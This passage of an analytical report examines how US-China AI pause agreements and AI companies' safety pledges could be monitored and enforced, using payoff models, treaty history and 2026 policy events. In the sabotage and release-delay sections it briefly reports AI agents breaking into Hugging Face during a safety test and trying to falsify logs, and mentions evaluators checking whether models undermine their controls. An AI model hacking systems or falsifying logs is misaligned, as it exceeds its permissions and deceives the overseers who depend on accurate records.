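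Leaked research would also shorten the agreement. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread adds almost three months to the follower's initial catch-up time, so inspections that spread those methods faster would reduce that time. His monitoring cost includes only resources, not the risk that inspections leak research.

### Does monitoring the hardware make cheating less tempting?

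Monitoring built into chips could make cheating less attractive. If it raised the chance of timely detection from 32% to 60%, the expected value of a secret breakout in Gan's example would fall to 1.9, well below the 2.5 from cooperation. But an undetected breakout would still be worth 3.2, so a government that was confident of hiding its programme would be as tempted as before.

Hardware reduces the temptation to cheat more directly if it also obstructs forbidden work. Chips could block large training jobs that lack approval, which would leave the cheater with fewer usable chips. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. An automatic block would also take effect without waiting for a government to decide.

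A state might reject such chips because a rival that could block forbidden work might block permitted work too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect the host, but a party that sided with the violator could delay the response. A state that planned to cheat could also stockpile older, unsecured chips before the agreement took effect, so hardware monitoring would deter it only if inspectors had a reliable count of existing chips.

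### Plan A and the price of a freeze

A freeze on AI development holds the follower in second place. China might refuse one for that reason, as the Soviet Union may have done with the missile freeze proposed in 1964. The United States might refuse if it expected its lead to become decisive without a freeze.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, shows what the two countries would have to settle. As Gan summarises it, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Both sides also make their research visible, which would help inspectors but might help the country that is behind catch up.

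Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's example can support. The two are not directly comparable, because Plan A leaves six years to make monitoring cheaper. But Plan A also pauses at a higher level of AI capability than Gan's example, which pauses when AI can first automate machine-learning engineering. A breakout from that higher level could be quicker, because in Gan's model, systems that surpass human scientists make research ten times as fast with the same computing power.

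The two countries could cap the number of chips as well as pause research. If computing power stopped growing, a breakout in the fourth year would be no faster than one in the first. This follows from Gan's equations, although he does not propose a cap. The cap would limit ordinary commercial use of AI for years, and a follower with fewer chips would ask why it should accept having fewer permanently.

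The countries in Gan's model do not bargain over their shares of strategic control, but his payoffs show what would happen if they did. Suppose an agreement gave the follower a share *s*, while a race would still leave each country with half. The follower's payoff from cooperating would then be 0.9(1 + 4*s*) − 0.2, before monitoring costs. If the leader's window stayed at 12 months, the two countries could enforce the following shares.

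| Months since the pause began | Follower's window in months | Shares for the follower that both would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.433 to 0.567 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.474 to 0.567 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.497 to 0.567 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.542 to 0.567 |

A leader that insisted on 55% of control could start the freeze but not sustain it for a year. If it gave the follower 56.7%, the freeze could last until about month 28, nine months longer than under an equal split. A leader that wants a long freeze may therefore have to offer terms that improve for the follower over time.

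A longer freeze also gives both sides more reason to argue over its terms, as in Fearon's theory. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra 0.1 a year is worth about 0.10 over a one-year freeze and 0.39 over five years. In Fearon's model, delay hurts both sides, but a follower that is catching up may expect better terms next year.

The follower may be in its best position to bargain when it has nearly caught up with the leader, but the agreement is then harder to enforce, and neither side may be able to rely on it. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two could not sustain a pause at Gan's original monitoring cost, though they could at least begin one at half that cost.

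The leader could offer the follower something besides control, such as access to chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could relax its export bans, giving China more chips and American companies more sales. But Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for the Nvidia chips the United States allows, because China is building its own. The offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve, and the extra chips would help the follower catch up faster if it later cheated.

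### Small programmes, hidden sites and doubtful leads

Monitoring large numbers of chips will miss progress that does not need them. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a training run that needed 16,000 chips when the agreement began would need only 1,000 four years later. Governments could lower the threshold for inspection as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to enter many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses.

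Gan's equations suggest that a hidden programme with a hundredth of the follower's usual research computing power would still reach the leader's level in about two years. Its own research would run only a tenth as fast, but the leader's methods would continue to spread, and in the model, learning them takes no computing power. That assumption favours the cheater, since developers usually have to test borrowed methods on chips. But even a much slower programme could succeed within Plan A's five-year pause.

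A large hidden data centre would be easier to find, because it needs a lot of electricity and satellites may see its construction. A state could avoid detection by spreading chips across many buildings or renting them abroad. The United States tried to prevent such renting in November 2026 with rules that restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Counting the chips inside China and the United States would therefore not be enough for a treaty, and inspectors would need access to data centres in other countries too.

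Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would remain the main protection against small programmes. They need not be very reliable to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough, provided governments weigh the odds as he does. A government that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10% with a 12-month window, the countries would need about three and a half times the most monitoring that either would pay for.

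Cheating would also probably not give a state a decisive lead. Gan's equations do not support his assumption that a follower wins strategic control once it reaches the leader's frozen level. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower temporarily overtakes the leader. The leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. A breakout is decisive in his model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state can use it to disable its rival's programme.

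If leads are less decisive than governments fear, agreements are easier to enforce. If a successful breakout brought 2.8 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would fall from 32% to 17%, and the pause could continue past month 31. But governments would act on their beliefs about the lead. A government convinced that the lead would be permanent would demand as much monitoring as if it were.

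### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival approaching AI dominance. The state might begin by covertly interfering with training, then launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think it already describes the great powers' situation, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

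The threat would help deter cheating if governments believed it. In Gan's example, a cheater that is caught still gets 1.0 from the race. If sabotage reduced this to zero, a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough, and the pause could last until about month 30. Sabotage could also stop a programme that the other side had no time to match.

But a saboteur still has to know when to act. Without inspectors, it would have to judge from intelligence whether a rival was close to a decisive lead, and the evidence might be no clearer than the early signs of a treaty violation. It might wait too long for certainty, or act early and attack an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond that states should make clear which projects would provoke sabotage and what steps would follow. This would reduce the uncertainty, but two governments that agreed on these terms would already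 have much of an agreement.

The target would also adapt. It could harden its data centres, spread its chips across more sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere in case a building is bombed. These precautions would make later monitoring harder, and the target might shut inspectors out after an attack, as Iran did in 2025.

A nuclear power could also retaliate, so a threat to bomb its data centres is credible only if the attacker would rather risk war than fall behind. Supporters can reply that covert sabotage is less risky and that even a modest chance of it may deter, but this argument is stronger for small acts of interference than for an attack large enough to stop a national programme. In a crisis, each side might strike early because it expects the other to.

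AI systems could start such a crisis by accident. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents, programs that act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If the target had been a Chinese laboratory, China's government might have mistaken the intrusion for American sabotage. A working incident channel would let the United States explain the intrusion before China responded, though China would still have to decide whether to believe it.

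## Commitments among AI developers

Unlike the governments in Gan's model, AI companies have an authority above them. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both operate under American law, so a court could hold them to a contract or a statute. No contract or statute yet requires them to slow down, so for now any joint restraint depends on promises that each company prefers to keep.

Competition for customers makes such promises harder to keep, because a company that holds back a better model can lose customers within months, so its rivals gain a lot by releasing theirs. But competition also makes the promises easier to keep, because a release is public and a rival with a finished model can respond with its own within weeks, much faster than a state can build missiles. Competitors have a much harder time seeing what a company does with a model before release.

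A state can sue a company for deceiving the public about safety, which makes a public promise riskier to break. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay releases could count as one. A cartel would use the same measures that would make a delay last, such as sharing release plans and punishing whoever releases early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies may therefore be unable even to negotiate terms that they would all keep.

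A company can partly avoid this problem by publishing a policy of its own that depends on what its rivals do, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

### How rivals' conduct enters the companies' policies

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

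Rivals' conduct now enters the policy in three situations:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
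| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is highly capable if it could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. For now, Anthropic's test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

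Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have such a model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor can make the strong argument, so Anthropic is not committed to delaying. It must still publish its assessment of the risk. If its case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve.

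Making the pledge conditional could have given rivals a reason to hold back, but the condition in the second row fails if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be 41%. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a condition holds, and admits that it will often lack the information to know.

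One of the people behind the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text was clearly unconditional, so the change was massive. The critic's argument is stronger, because outsiders can check a condition written into a policy but cannot predict when a company will rewrite it.

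GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains another weakness of the old pledge. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

OpenAI's policy starts from the opposite position. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* keeps the company's safeguards in place by default but allows it to adjust them if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first:

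- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily than Anthropic's, because a competitor's release is public while Anthropic's estimate of its own lead is not. But OpenAI also decides for itself whether its condition is met. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

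Neither policy does much to penalize a careless rival. A state that answers a forbidden missile with one of its own takes away the violator's advantage, but a company that responds to a rival by lowering its own safeguards may win back some customers while exposing the public to more risk. The rival will be deterred only if it fears the lost sales or the added danger, and a company that feared the danger would probably have been more careful already.

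### When would a release delay last?

Suppose two companies have each finished a new model and are deciding whether to hold it back for more safety tests. The tests will take six months on average, but nobody knows when they will end. If the date were known, each company would have a reason to release shortly before it. Each month that both wait is worth $20 million to each company, because an accident with either model could bring lawsuits and stricter rules for both. The whole delay is therefore worth $120 million to each on average.

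A company that releases alone takes customers worth $60 million a month from the other. This lasts until the other releases too or the tests end. After that neither has an advantage, which counts as zero. If the response lag is *L* months, the cheater is alone in the market for an average of

6(1 − e^(−*L*/6)) months

With a lag of one month, cheating brings about $55 million, so both companies would rather wait. With a lag of three months, cheating brings $142 million, which is more than the delay is worth. The delay can last only if the lag is below about 2.4 months.

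Each company must also decide whether to wait in the first place, without knowing whether its rival will. Suppose the lag is one month and the first company thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*. If the first company waits, it gains 120 when the rival waits and loses 55 when the rival releases. If it releases, it gains 55 when the rival waits and nothing when the rival also releases. Waiting is better if *p* is above 55/120, or about 46%. The table gives this minimum probability for other lags and for different amounts of revenue at stake.

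| Response lag | $30 million a month at stake | $60 million a month | $120 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| 1 month | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 2 months | 43% | 85% | never worth waiting |
| 3 months | 59% | never worth waiting | never worth waiting |

If customers who switch tend to stay, each month alone in the market is worth more, which moves the companies to the right in the table. More rivals also make waiting riskier. If each of four rivals independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is 66%.

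The response lag depends on what the companies have promised. If they promised to hold back finished models, everyone sees a breach the day it happens, and a rival might respond within two weeks. If they promised to stop training, a company could keep training for months before anyone noticed, and a rival that had kept its promise would have no finished model to release.

Delaying releases is therefore the easiest kind of restraint for companies to enforce themselves. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, suggested a similar approach. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

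Such a delay would not address some of the most serious risks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company could also use a withheld model to speed up its own research, gaining an advantage while appearing to wait.

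### The pledges of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't commit their employers to anything, so no company can breach the letter, but its signatories can pressure a company by speaking out or leaving.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three steps:

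1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other developers did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

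On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord does not limit the pace of development, appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method.

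| Pledge | Who could observe a breach | What would follow one |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators | The evaluators, who can tell the public if their terms allow it | Criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit if the company misled the public |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Evaluators inside each company | Nothing so far, because the companies have agreed on no limit |
| White House accord | The company's own staff, directors and chosen auditor | No legal penalty under the accord |

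Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The pledge on evaluators has had the clearest results. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

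OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI limits what the team can see, but has agreed to let Apollo explain those limits publicly.

Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.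 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but not Altman's pledge. This seems right, because the accord requires an independent assessment but sets no minimum access, so a company can comply while giving evaluators much less access than an employee would have.

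Outsiders noticed the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's programme almost immediately, but the only consequence so far has been criticism. Anthropic had not made METR's access conditional on what OpenAI did, so it had no threat to carry out. A pledge of this kind can last without a penalty, because admitting six evaluators is a small burden for a company compared with delaying a product.

Evaluators could nevertheless help to enforce a more expensive promise. In the example with $60 million a month at stake, suppose a company gains as much from using its model secretly as from releasing it. Waiting is never worthwhile if its rival needs three months to find out and respond, but it becomes worthwhile at 46% confidence if evaluators cut that lag to one month. METR is well placed to do this because it now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would have to be free to report a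 breach quickly, and neither company would let it pass commercial plans to the other. Each company also chooses its own evaluators, who may hesitate to criticise a company that can decline to invite them back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes another mechanism, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This rewards good conduct without any agreement between rivals, so it should raise few problems under competition law. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the mechanism works best for practices that are easy to copy. He acknowledges that the race works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's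 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore pushing its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

### Laws, audits and fines

In the November essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called in an earlier essay for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft.

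A law could solve problems that promises can't. It would cover companies that refused to promise anything. If it required a delay, companies would not have to risk breaking competition law by agreeing on one themselves. It could also punish a violator without relying on a rival to do so by lowering its own safeguards.

Some outside enforcement already exists. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a similar law required the delay in the example, with $60 million a month at stake and a three-month lag. Cheating would bring in $142 million and waiting $120 million, so the expected fine would have to be at least $22 million to deter cheating. A company with annual revenue of $1.2 billion would face a maximum fine of $36 million, which would deter cheating only if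 the company saw at least about a 60% chance of paying the full amount.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit required by law doesn't depend on the company remaining willing to let auditors in. But yearly audits alone would be too slow to sustain the delay in the example, so they would need either a heavy penalty or help from evaluators who were at the company all year.

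Courts are even slower. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and describes the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

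The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each user the company had misled as one violation, and there were a million such users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

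If the suit succeeds, voluntary pledges will become more credible, because a company will risk a penalty for breaking them. But companies may also respond by promising less or making vaguer promises. OpenAI already describes its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The best argument for voluntary pledges is that companies can act on them quickly. Anthropic admitted METR about a month after Amodei's essay, whereas the Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who wants companies to set standards while legislators work on laws, because AI is advancing faster than legislation. Companies can also try several kinds of access and learn what evaluators need before a law requires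 a particular kind. A bad rule could be hard to change, and a law in one country does not bind developers elsewhere.

The case against relying on pledges is that companies have so far kept mainly the ones that required little of them. Anthropic had promised to pause if a situation it feared arose, but it dropped the promise before that happened. OpenAI offered less access than Altman had promised. The signatories of the White House accord may well comply with it, but AI developers were already testing their own models and publishing safety assessments, so compliance would be weak evidence that they would give up revenue to keep a pledge. Downs and colleagues made the same point about shallow treaties.

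The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The most useful step to codify would be a minimum level of access for evaluators. Companies could then no longer compete by giving evaluators less access than that, and a regulator would have evidence of a breach well before a yearly audit or a lawsuit could provide it.
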